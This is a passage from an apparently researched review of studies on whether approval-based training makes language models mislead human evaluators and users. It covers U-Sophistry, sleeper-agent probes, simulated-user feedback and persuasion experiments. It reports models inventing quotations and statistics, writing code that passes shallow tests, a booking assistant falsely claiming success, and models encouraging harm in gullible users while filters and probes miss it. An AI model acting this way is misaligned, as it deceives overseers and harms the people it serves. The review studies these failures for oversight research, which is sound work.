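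In one game the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes. People had to guess which scene the speaker meant, but the listener got it right. The two agents might have come to use the sentence to mean a yellow hat, or some difference in brightness that no person would think to mention.

The evidence for the eight-point gap at the end is strong, but the evidence that people's understanding got worse is weaker. If each figure is based on 400 human judgments, as in the paper's main comparison, a fall from 92 to 88 percent is close to what chance could produce. Most of the gap opened because the listener got better at using something in true captions that people did not see.

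Freezing the listener prevents the two agents from adapting to each other. When Lazaridou and colleagues did this with a listener that had learned from human captions, a speaker of the selecting type reached 93 percent with that listener and 86 percent with people. With a co-trained listener, the same type of speaker had reached 92 and 81 percent, so freezing narrowed the gap from 11 points to 7. *Calibrate your listeners!*, a 2021 paper on training pragmatic speakers, found that speakers did well in new games with the listener they had trained with, but badly with a separately trained one. A policy can learn the peculiarities of a frozen reward model in the same way that a speaker can learn those of a frozen listener.

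Other researchers tried to preserve the language by changing the training schedule. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) starts from a model trained on human data, then alternates task training with imitation. Lu and colleagues found that this method left agents worse at predicting human text, while another method, which trains on the task and human examples together, could collapse late in training. They combined the two methods.

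### Newer language models

Language models that start with much better English may be less likely to drift from it. Liao and colleagues had copies of GPT-3.5 negotiate over books, hats and balls. Each player had private values for the items, and players who failed to agree got nothing. After each of ten rounds of 500 games, they fine-tuned the model on the dialogues with above-average scores. In the semi-competitive version, where players keep their own points, the model's average score against people rose from 0.8 to 4.9. In the cooperative version, where players share the total, it rose from 4.6 to 11.6.

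The messages also became more accurate. GPT-4 checked them for false statements about a player's own values, impossible proposals and contradictions of what the players had agreed. The share of messages with such a fault fell from 27 to 6 percent in the semi-competitive game and from 24 to 4 percent in the cooperative one. Liao and colleagues contrast this with the 2017 negotiators, which lied more after training against each other. They suggest that ten rounds may be too few for a model to overfit to itself. Scores with people in the cooperative game had begun to decline before the tenth round. In a third version of the game, where one player's gain was the other's loss, the training did not carry over to other partners, and the models routinely failed to reach agreements with people.

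Without further training, models can also settle on conventions that work poorly with people. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) asked pairs to describe ambiguous geometric figures to each other over 50 turns. Pairs of GPT-5 copies improved from 56 to 99 percent accuracy, and human pairs from 81 to 93. Mixed pairs of a person and GPT-5 began at 54 percent and reached only about 70. When the researchers told GPT-5 to write short, humanlike descriptions, its messages matched people's in length, but mixed pairs still did worse than human pairs. This shows a gap in shared meaning that imitating human style did not close. The gap is not drift, because the mixed pairs did badly from the first turns. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) likewise concludes that when agents train together, their messages move away from ordinary language but stay useful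 to the agents, unless developers constrain both syntax and meaning.

### When the reader rewards an impression

An overseer who scores reports bases the reward on their own judgment, but in these games the reward depends on a fact, which is whether the listener picked the right picture. A speaker that misinformed its listener would lose the reward too, so the agents keep passing useful information even as their words drift away from English. A person who knew the code could recover the truth from "punk".

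Approval involves no such check. If the overseer credits "all tests pass" after a failed run, training makes the agent send the phrase after more failures, as in the three-report example. It doesn't push the agent to change the phrase or give it a private meaning, because the phrase earns its score through its ordinary meaning. There is therefore no code a reader could use to work out which of the claims were true.

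An overseer who reads ordinary language and never learns the agent's habits also discourages gibberish. Training on approval may therefore keep reports fluent while they become less accurate, which is nearly the reverse of what happened to the translators. Language drift is good evidence that training can change any aspect of a message that the reward doesn't check. It is weak evidence that training makes messages less honest, and in the negotiation results, training made messages more truthful where false ones lost both players the deal.

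### What fluency checks and KL penalties can catch

A fluency check scores a message without comparing it to the situation the message describes. It catches repetition such as "camping camping", but it gives "all tests pass" the same score whether or not the tests passed.

The KL penalty depends on the situation, but it remains small for false reports that the starting model already wrote fairly often. A policy that moves all its probability to a claim with a starting probability of 0.05 has a KL divergence of $\log 20$, or about 3. In the picture game, the speaker without a KL penalty produced messages with an average log probability of about −280 given the picture, compared with −8 for the captioner's, a difference of more than 270. The two settings are not directly comparable, but a penalty strong enough to rule out such gibberish could still penalize a common false claim only slightly.

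Pragmatic drift can produce an even smaller divergence. Suppose a speaker starts out equally likely to send any of five true captions and learns to send only one of them. The divergence is $\log 5$, or about 1.6, which is the maximum for a choice among these five. It would be the same if the speaker had learned to choose the caption that is clearest to human readers.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that results depart further from the ideal as the reward's error grows and the penalty weakens. But a strong penalty also limits what training can achieve. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove that when one model trains alone and is rewarded only for correct final answers, any cap on its divergence from human language lowers the highest reward it can reach. They have not yet tested this result. Their measure of divergence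 covers the answers as well as the written reasoning, so a model that answered correctly more often than people would count as having drifted even if its style had not changed. The result therefore does not prove that readable writing reduces accuracy.

Detecting semantic drift requires comparing the message with the thing it describes. Lee and colleagues used photographs for this, and the equivalent for a coding agent would be its command logs or a test suite. To detect pragmatic drift, Lazaridou and colleagues showed the messages to people who had not taken part in the training and counted how often those people picked the right scene. The researchers could do this only because they knew which scene was right.

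## Do trained models come to mislead human evaluators?

Wen and colleagues tested whether trained models come to mislead human evaluators. They trained language models on automatic stand-ins for human approval, asked people to judge the models' output, and compared those judgments with the truth. They call the effect they were looking for *U-Sophistry*. The U stands for "unintended", because nobody asks the model to mislead or intends to reward it for doing so.

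### The tasks and the training rewards

Wen and colleagues chose two tasks in which a computer can calculate the true reward. The first used QuALITY, a set of reading questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Three to five people with no time limit had settled the correct answer to each question. The researchers kept that answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to pick one and write an argument for it. The second task used APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed every unit test for its problem, an average of 34. Each unit test compares the program's output on one input with the expected output.

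Llama 2 answered the questions and Deepseek-Coder wrote the programs. Both models had about 7 billion parameters. The researchers first fine-tuned each model on examples of its task, then trained it with reinforcement learning, using a stand-in for human approval as the reward.

They built two reward models for the questions. The task-specific one learned from 8,525 examples of people judging answers and arguments of this kind. The general one learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users type a prompt and choose the better of two models' replies.

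The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to fit a reward model, so they looked at how people check code. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore rewarded the policy whenever its program passed the two easiest tests in APPS, the ones the starting model passed most often. This reward agreed with human verdicts almost as well as people agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.59, against 0.63), even though it seems very lax. The full test suite agreed less well, at 0.49.

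### What the evaluators found

Thirty-five freelance readers judged the answers, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. The readers had three minutes with the question, the passage, and the model's answer and argument. The students had ten minutes and could run the program on tests they wrote themselves. The evaluators didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after reinforcement learning, and they earned more for correct verdicts. Wen and colleagues started with 45 readers and 20 students but dropped those who did badly in a trial round, including readers who blindly agreed with the model. The remaining evaluators were therefore probably harder to fool than typical annotators.

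Each evaluator stated how confident they were that an output was correct, and confidence above 50 percent counted as approval. The table shows the results for 250 problems per task.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
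| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three settings, while approval and the false positive rate both rose, as Wen and colleagues had predicted. With the task-specific reward model, readers ended up misjudging more than half of the answers. They probably also became less willing to accept correct answers, because if half the answers were wrong, a 24-point rise in the false positive rate would by itself add 12 points to approval, but approval rose by only 6.

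The false positive rates cover only problems that both versions of the model got wrong, roughly 100 per task. If each problem had one verdict per version, increases of 18 to 24 points would be around three standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. Between 71 and 90 percent of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more mistakes on the trained model's output. The statistical evidence for this was strong for the questions (p = 0.003 with each reward model) but borderline for the programs (p = 0.049), which only ten students evaluated.

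The evaluators didn't become less careful. Readers used their full three minutes with both versions of the model. Students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied.

### How wrong outputs became more convincing

Both the starting and trained versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but training made it more plausible. On a question about redirecting funds to open-access journals, both versions chose the same wrong answer. The starting version gave a loose argument about publishers' costs. The trained version added what looked like quotations, with named researchers and estimates of how much open access would be worth to several national economies. An evaluator approved the trained version's answer because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

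The starting model also contradicted itself, which exposed its wrong answers. In one case it began by defending answer A and ended up defending answer B. The trained model defended one answer throughout, and its reasoning errors were harder to spot. Readers more often marked its wrong answers as correct with complete confidence.

Training made the incorrect programs harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. Students could no longer find mistakes by following the logic, so they relied on their own tests, and the trained model's wrong programs often passed all of them. In one pair of wrong programs, the starting model's version passed 58.3 percent of the full test suite but failed the first test an evaluator wrote. The trained model's version passed 26.8 percent of the full suite but passed every test the evaluator wrote. Training also removed some of the mistakes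 that students looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

These programs are the agent's work and contain no claims about it, so they aren't reports in the ordinary sense. The programming result is evidence that rewarding work for passing a shallow check produces work that passes other people's shallow checks. The arguments in the reading task are closer to a coding agent's closing message, since both give the overseer reasons to accept the result.

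### A detector for planted misbehavior

Wen and colleagues also asked whether a detector designed to find deliberate misbehavior could catch these errors. The detector was a *probe*, a simple classifier that works on the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text (its activations). Other researchers had used a probe on a *sleeper agent*, a model trained to write flawed code whenever a certain trigger appeared in the prompt.

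To build the probe, those researchers recorded a model's activations on two short exchanges about whether it was a helpful AI, one ending in "yes" and the other in "no". The difference between the two sets of activations defines a direction, and the probe scores new output by how far its activations lie along that direction. On the sleeper agent, the probe's AUROC was 99.3 percent. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen bad output a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would score 50 percent.

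Wen and colleagues added a small neural network to the probe and searched for the best settings, but the probe still did little better than guessing on their RLHF model. This may be because a sleeper agent switches between two kinds of behavior, which leaves a clear difference in its activations, while the RLHF model may write right and wrong programs in much the same way. That would fit report drift, which requires no plan to deceive. But a failed probe is weak evidence that the model had no information about its errors, because a different probe might have found it.

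### Training on correct answers instead

Reinforcement learning might make a model more convincing whatever the reward. To check this, the researchers trained the models again on the true reward, which rewarded only correct answers or programs that passed every test. People then judged the output on 160 of the 250 problems.

This time correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate increased far less than it had with the stand-in rewards. On the reading questions, the model's arguments were generally unconvincing, and readers often chose "unsure". On the programs, evaluators became more confident and their confidence matched the facts better.

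The difference suggests that the stand-in rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made the models misleading. The control also shows that the training code could improve correctness when the reward depended on it.

But the control doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of an imperfect reader. In the reading task, the true reward depended only on which answer the model chose, so training on it didn't reward better arguments, while the reward models scored the argument too. The comparison therefore shows that scoring arguments with these reward models made wrong answers more convincing. These reward models couldn't check the argument against the passage, and one that could might have had a different effect.

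### The missing passages

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examine the code and report that, during training, the reward models received the question, the two possible answers and the model's response, but never the passage. The reward models could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was right.

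The policy also lacked most of the passage, because the code cut each one to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and it judged that 86 to 88 percent of the shortened ones lacked enough information to answer the question. When they reran the original training, each policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

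They then fixed one of the three settings, the reading task with the general reward model. They gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. Llama 2 can't process such long texts, so they switched to Llama 3.1. They also had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy now rose from 49 to 72 percent over training, and the reward rose too.

A further run kept the new model and prompts but cut the passages again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests the policy had learned so little because of the missing text. With the original code, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose, but in this run it did not, so some of the original result must have depended on the older model or its prompts.

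Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that the restrictions were part of the design, because real evaluators also have limited information. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentions the restrictions, and that developers running an ordinary RLHF pipeline would treat them as serious bugs.

An overseer who can't see the evidence is fairly realistic, since anyone who scores a coding agent's closing message without running the code is in that position. It is less common for the policy to lack the evidence too, and to have no option to reply that it can't tell. Drift is more likely when honest work is a harder way to get the same score, and in the reading experiment honest work was mostly impossible. The experiment is therefore good evidence about what happens when a model can't do its task and the overseer can't tell whether it did. It provides little evidence about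 how often ordinary RLHF creates that situation.

### What the repaired experiment leaves open

Chandna and colleagues showed that approval training can greatly improve accuracy when the policy and the reward model both have the passage. They did not repeat the human evaluation, so their run doesn't show whether the remaining wrong answers became more convincing.

Training could make wrong answers much harder to catch and still mislead readers slightly less often overall. Suppose that readers of the repaired model had the same false positive rates as in the original experiment, 46.7 percent before training and 70.2 percent after. The share of answers that were wrong would fall from 51 percent to 28 percent, so the share of all cases in which readers accepted a wrong answer would fall from 24 percent to 20 percent.

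Chandna and colleagues inspected the programming experiment without rerunning it. The experiment's code cut off the problem description in roughly a third of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens. They suggest that the limit may have encouraged dense code, which could explain part of the loss of readability, though nobody has measured how much. A more basic weakness is that the experiment rewarded programs for passing two easy tests, which left nearly all of the true requirements unchecked. A developer with a better test suite would not use such a reward, but one who relied on quick human verdicts might get something close to it.

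The critics agree that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they consider the risk plausible for future models. They dispute the size of the effect and whether it arises in standard training.

The short time limits probably raised the error rates, since experts with hours to spare would catch more mistakes. But Wen and colleagues note that much of the crowdsourced feedback developers use comes from untrained people who spend perhaps a minute on each judgment. Model size is harder to account for, because a stronger model can more often win approval by being right, as the repaired run suggests, but may also argue better when it is wrong.

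Some evidence for the second possibility comes from *consultancy* experiments, in which an adviser argues for an assigned answer that is correct only half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on the oversight of AI systems, describes a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues that varied the strength of the model giving the advice. Judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result. Unlike these advisers, however, a policy trained on approval can choose the answer that is easiest to defend.

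### Other experiments with human readers

Later experiments with people have tested parts of this process. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest. Across three experiments, 76,977 people in Britain discussed political issues with language models instructed to persuade them. The researchers used 56,283 additional conversations to train a reward model to predict how far each reply would shift a person's opinion. The persuading model then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

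This selection increased persuasion by 2.3 percentage points in open-source models, and by an average of 0.6 points in models that AI companies had already trained extensively for conversation. The researchers checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims. The training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Conversations with more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per claim, which may help explain why invented statistics convinced Wen and colleagues' readers.

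Here the reward came from measured changes in real people's opinions, so the result doesn't depend on a guess about how readers behave. But the participants weren't acting as overseers or judging whether answers were correct, and the models had been told to persuade them.

Preference training can also reduce accuracy before any reward is involved. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters on a public set of human preferences. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of truthfulness, fell by an average of 25 percent. Most of the drop came when the models learned to imitate the answers people had preferred, before the later step that optimized for preferences. If the study had compared only the raw and finished models, the whole drop would have appeared to come from the reward. Wen and colleagues avoided this mistake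 by taking their "before" measurements after the imitation step.

Some experiments leave the model unchanged and vary the explanations people see with its answers. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates answers to science and mathematics problems that were too hard for them. Half of the answers were wrong. Some people saw only the answer, while others also saw the model's reasoning, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against the answer. Each group had 25 people, and each person judged eight answers.

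The paper's figures imply that people accepted about 53 percent of wrong answers when they saw only the answer, 55 percent when they also saw the reasoning, 58 percent with a one-sided argument and 47 percent with arguments on both sides. With about 100 wrong answers per group, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The reasoning had a larger effect on correct answers, raising acceptance from 61 to 76 percent. The paper concludes that reasoning and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are correct, which is a stronger claim than these figures support.

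Tone can also affect how closely people check. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 participants a model's reasoning about moral situations, altered to include omissions, contradictions or invented details. Participants often trusted the flawed reasoning if they agreed with its conclusion. A confident tone reduced their scrutiny but hardly changed how much they agreed with the model or said they trusted it. A developer who monitored only users' ratings could therefore miss the drop in scrutiny.

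Debate may help people judge better. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges tried to identify which debater was defending the correct answer. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 percent before the debate to 57.6 percent after. On related subtopics it rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, but the paper reports a p-value of 1.0 for that increase, so this is no real evidence that the benefit carries over.

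## What happens when users, customers or voters supply the approval?

Wen and colleagues' evaluators earned more when their verdicts were correct, but ordinary users have no such incentive. They click a thumbs-up, buy a product or vote for a candidate because a message appealed to them, and a developer can train a model on any of these responses. The data cost almost nothing, and pleasing users is good for business. Training a model this way on real people would be slow, and it would be unethical where bad advice could hurt them, so researchers have had language models play the users.

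### Thumbs-up from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. In four settings, users asked it to book flights or hotels, confided in it about problems such as gambling, asked whether to try something risky, or raised political questions. Another language model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained Llama on both groups, and repeated the process with the newly trained model.

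The booking setting most resembles a coding agent's closing report. The booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see, and users tended to rate the assistant poorly when it mentioned the error. Over training, the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to talk the user out of the trip, or to ask for more details as if nothing had gone wrong. In the setting about personal problems, a trained model told a pharmacist with a gambling habit that selling medication from work was "more like a temporary loan."

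These behaviors appeared within a few rounds, although the starting model rarely showed most of them. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to measure how often they occurred. The same pattern appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. But the researchers designed the settings so that harmful replies would often receive more reward. The experiment therefore shows that training can produce such replies when users reward them, but it does not show how often real users do.

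### Targeting 2 percent of users

Most people with a gambling problem would probably not reward a chatbot for encouraging it. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the users in this setting into "gameable" ones, who rewarded encouragement, and others, who rewarded sound advice. The model saw some background on each user's character, which suggested that the gameable ones were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in them while treating the others appropriately.

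The formula for the best policy predicts this because it applies separately to each situation, and the situation includes information about the user. Training can therefore change how the model treats a few users while leaving its average behavior almost the same. Suppose training raises the probability of a harmful reply to gameable users from 1 in 1,000 to 1. The KL divergence is then $\log 1000$, or about 6.9, for those users, but only 0.14 when averaged over all users.

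Public benchmarks can also miss such a change. Williams and colleagues tested the trained models for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity. The models often scored about the same as the original, and the model trained with 2 percent gameable users showed no difference.

The model could also identify gameable users from cues that had nothing to do with gullibility. In one version, half the users were gameable, and the two groups' notes differed only in that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to use the color. In another version, the two groups began with identical notes and messages, so the model had to tell them apart from their later replies. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent of those with the others.

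Paid annotators are less exposed to this kind of targeting. A model usually has no information about which annotator will score its answer, so it can learn only the weaknesses that annotators share.

### Safety data and filters

One of the two defenses Williams and colleagues tried was to mix standard safety examples into every round of training. In the setting about personal problems, this did little to reduce harmful behavior, even when safety examples made up 75 percent of the data. But it improved the model's benchmark scores, so a developer who relied on them could have concluded the problem was solved.

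The other defense used GPT-4o-mini to filter out conversations it considered harmful before the policy trained on them. The researchers tried several versions, including one that gave the filter written principles and one that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harmful behavior, but no version was consistently best. In the booking setting, it stopped the assistant from falsely claiming success, but the assistant learned to steer users away from booking instead, which the filter detected less well. In the settings about personal problems and politics, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the policy still learned harmful behavior from the borderline conversations that remained.

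### Satisfied shoppers and misleading advice

A chatbot can also mislead without stating anything false. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured several ways of doing this. It took the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech made without regard for whether it is true.

The models came from the same group's earlier paper, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which trained Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to advise shoppers choosing among three products. The chatbot had a list of each product's features, some marked "not specified", while the shopper could see at most the prices. Llama-3.1-70B played the shoppers and chose which of two chatbot services it preferred. The researchers used 10,000 of these comparisons for training, so the feedback in this RLHF came from a language model rather than from people.

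Each shopper also received a purchase score: −1 for buying a product without the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, depending on its price. As training continued, shoppers' satisfaction rose while their purchase scores fell. With Llama-2-7b, the average score became negative, so shoppers would have done better on average by buying nothing. When shoppers gave feedback only after learning what they had bought, their purchase scores improved instead.

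In *Machine Bullshit*, the share of replies with a perfect satisfaction rating of 5 rose above 80 percent after RLHF. OpenAI's o3-mini then checked replies for four kinds of misleading language. The table gives the reported increases in such language on the shopping task, on 2,400 scenarios covering 100 assistant roles, and on political questions.

| Kind of language | Meaning | Shopping | Assistant roles | Politics |
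|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | Fluent, persuasive wording with no substance | +39.8% | +9.4% | +6.1% |
| Paltering | True statements that mislead by leaving something out | +57.8% | +7.9% | +4.1% |
| Weasel words | Vague wording that avoids a definite claim | +26.8% | +9.9% | +9.8% |
| Unverified claims | Confident assertions without evidence | +55.6% | +9.4% | +4.2% |

The paper's text doesn't specify whether these increases are relative or in percentage points. It describes the rise in perfect ratings as "a 48% increase", which would mean a starting share of about 54 percent if the increase is relative, or about 32 percent if it is in percentage points.

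One shopper needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. Before RLHF, the chatbot named the two models that had one and identified the cheaper, at $302. After RLHF, it recommended a $268 model as the cheapest that "may meet your requirement". It didn't mention that this model's filter type was not specified. The recommendation was literally true, and Liang and colleagues classify it as paltering.

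Paltering also became more harmful to shoppers. In a regression that included all four kinds of language, paltering was associated with a purchase score 0.49 lower before RLHF and 0.89 lower afterwards. The drop associated with unverified claims stayed between 0.5 and 0.6. Weasel words did slight harm before RLHF and no detectable harm afterwards.

People find these categories hard to apply. Ten participants judged each reply, and their agreement was only slightly better than chance (between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The machine grader matched the majority in 70 to 90 percent of cases. The participants saw only the conversation, not the private information that some assistants had, so omissions would have been hard to spot.

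A simpler test avoids the four categories. Liang and colleagues set up 3,600 shopping scenarios. The cheapest product had the required feature in a third of them and lacked it in another third, and in the rest there was no information about the feature. A language model then checked whether the chatbot had claimed the product had the feature.

| What the chatbot's list gave | Llama-3-8b before | Llama-3-8b after | Llama-2-7b before | Llama-2-7b after |
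|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

When Llama-3-8b claimed that a product had the feature, it was correct 73 percent of the time before training and 39 percent afterwards. A shopper who ignored the chatbot and assumed every product had the feature would have been right 33 percent of the time. Training had removed most of the claim's value as information, as the cheap-talk models predict, but these shoppers rated the service more highly.

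### Sales, votes and likes

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to compete for an audience. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the source. For each source, the model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them.

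El and Zou used two training methods. In *rejection fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred. In *text feedback*, it also learns to predict the audience's comments on both messages. GPT-4o then graded messages written for 1,024 new sources in each task.

The abstract reports 6.3 percent more sales with 14.0 percent more deceptive marketing, a 4.9 percent gain in vote share with 22.3 percent more disinformation, and 7.5 percent more engagement with 188.6 percent more disinformation. The gains and the harms are measured on different scales. Nobody bought anything, and "6.3 percent more sales" means that the trained model won 56.3 percent of its contests against the untrained one, where 50 percent would be a tie. The harm figures are relative increases, which can be large when the starting rate is small. On social media, the share of posts with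 disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 percent, or from about 17 to about 49 of 1,024 posts. That increase of 3.13 percentage points is 188.6 percent of the starting rate.

The paired figures also don't always come from the same model. The table shows what happened within individual runs.

| Task, model and training method | Wins above 50% | Harm rate before | Harm rate after | Change in points | Relative change |
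|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama, rejection fine-tuning | +6.26 | 2.28% | 2.41% | +0.13 | +5.7% |
| Sales, Llama, text feedback | +5.93 | 2.28% | 2.60% | +0.32 | +14.0% |
| Elections, Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | +2.41 | 5.70% | 6.97% | +1.27 | +22.3% |
| Elections, Llama, text feedback | +4.87 | 5.08% | 6.41% | +1.33 | +26.2% |
| Social media, Qwen, text feedback | +7.51 | 1.66% | 4.79% | +3.13 | +188.6% |
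| Social media, Llama, text feedback | +2.43 | 7.78% | 5.53% | −2.25 | −28.9% |

In the abstract, only the social media pair comes from a single run. On the same task, Llama won more contests and produced less disinformation.

The evidence for more deceptive marketing is weak. GPT-4o graded the messages three times, and El and Zou averaged the results. For Llama with text feedback, GPT-4o counted 18 misleading pitches before training and 28 after in one round, and 26 both before and after in each of the other two. The whole 14.0 percent increase therefore came from one round. The evidence for the rise in Qwen's social media disinformation is much stronger, because the rise appeared in all three rounds and is about four times what chance variation between two samples of posts would typically produce.

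The deception that the grader detected also can't explain most of the audience gains. If 2.6 percent of Llama's pitches were misleading and all of them won, they would lift its win rate at most 1.3 points above 50 percent, far less than the 5.93 points it gained. For Qwen's social media posts, the limit is 2.4 of the 7.51 points gained. Most of the gain must have come from messages that the grader considered honest, which may have been better written or may have contained deception that the grader missed.

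### How much depends on the simulated audience and the grader

El and Zou repeated their experiments with a different simulated audience. Members of the original audience had short character biographies, while members of the new one were described only by age, sex, education level, income level, and whether they lived in an urban or rural area. The trained models again won more contests. Misleading pitches rose by an average of 18.0 percent and populist language by 19.3 percent, but election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly.

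With the original audience, training Qwen with text feedback raised its rate of social media disinformation by 188.6 percent, from 1.66 to 4.79 percent. With the new audience, the rate rose by 77.4 percent, from 2.70 to 4.79 percent. The increases differ only because the untrained model's rate differed between the two sets of experiments, even though no audience had yet influenced it.

GPT-4o counted as disinformation only numbers or quantitative claims that were not in the source. It would therefore miss a false statement without a number and flag a correct figure taken from elsewhere. Populist language, another of the paper's measures, isn't necessarily false.

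El and Zou compared the grader's labels with human annotations on 100 messages, and the labels matched on 88. The sample for each measure included only ten messages without the problem, too few to show how often the grader wrongly flags honest messages. If it did so 2 percent of the time, a check of ten honest messages would find no errors about four times out of five. But that error rate could account for most of the misleading pitches the grader found.

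El and Zou also tested the sales pitches on people. Thirty-eight participants compared pitches for 49 products, and the trained Llama model won 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 percent. It had won 55.9 percent with the simulated audience, so the gain in appeal carried over to real readers. The experiment didn't test whether people are attracted to deception, because at a rate of 2.6 percent, only about one of the 49 trained pitches would have been misleading. El and Zou note that real users may penalize fabricated claims because they can draw on outside knowledge.

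Real products provide some suggestive evidence. Williams and colleagues point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the only platforms publicly known to optimize user feedback, though this doesn't show that the training caused the harm.

These researchers measured honesty in trained models that were small by current standards. The Gemma-2 models had 2 to 27 billion parameters, and the others had 7 or 8 billion. A more capable chatbot might find honest ways to please more shoppers, but it couldn't give a product a feature it lacks, so it would have the same incentive to exaggerate to shoppers who can't check.

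### Did the models lose the truth or stop reporting it?

Liang and colleagues tested this directly on the shopping task. They asked the model a yes-or-no question about whether a product had the feature and took the probability of "yes" as its belief, $p$. They compared this with the claim it had made to the shopper, $y$, which is 1 if the claim was positive and 0 if it was negative. Their *Bullshit Index* is

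$$\text{BI}=1-|r(p,y)|,$$

where $r$ is the correlation between belief and claim. An index near 0 means that claims closely follow beliefs, and an index near 1 means that they are almost unrelated. A model that always claimed the opposite of its belief would also have an index of 0, but the correlation would be negative.

After RLHF, the index rose by 0.285 (95 percent confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues conclude that the models mainly became less committed to reporting the truth, rather than more confused about it. This explanation is reasonable for products that lacked the feature, because the chatbot's instructions contained the correct information and, when asked directly, it could still give an answer that differed from its sales talk.

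The conclusion is harder to apply to unspecified features, where positive claims rose most. For these features, the chatbot could accurately report only that it lacked information. The belief question offered no "don't know" option, so it couldn't measure whether the model still recognized that the information was missing. Liang and colleagues also caution that such probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty.

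Liang and colleagues found in the earlier paper that training on the shopping task also lowered scores on general tests of truthfulness and hallucination. Scores could fall because a model lost knowledge or because it carried over a habit of giving pleasing answers.

Williams and colleagues did not measure beliefs, but their booking assistant had the error message in its conversation, so missing information doesn't explain its false confirmations. They also asked a model trained in the personal-problems setting to write out its reasoning before replying, which it had not done in training. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and sometimes misread the user's situation to do so. If this reasoning reflected how the model reached its answers, training had changed more than what the model reported, but Williams and colleagues warn that it may not.

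El and Zou did not test what their models knew. In one example, a news article gave a death toll of at least 78, and the trained model's post gave it as 80. The correct number was in the prompt, but the model could have exaggerated it, rounded it or copied it wrongly.

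## Does a more capable machine judge stop the drift?

Many of the things people ask language models for, such as medical advice, essays and accounts of unfinished work, can't be checked automatically the way a test suite checks a program. For such tasks, developers often use a machine judge instead of human readers, who are slower and cost more. Many hope that a *reasoning judge*, which writes out its thinking before it gives a score, will be less likely to give a bad answer a high score. Reasoning judges can compare an answer with the instructions point by point, and they do better on standard tests of judging.

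A developer whose judge makes mistakes could replace it with a better one, keep a second judge out of training to check for problems, or change the judge as the policy changes. The evidence for these remedies varies considerably.

### Judges that reason before they score

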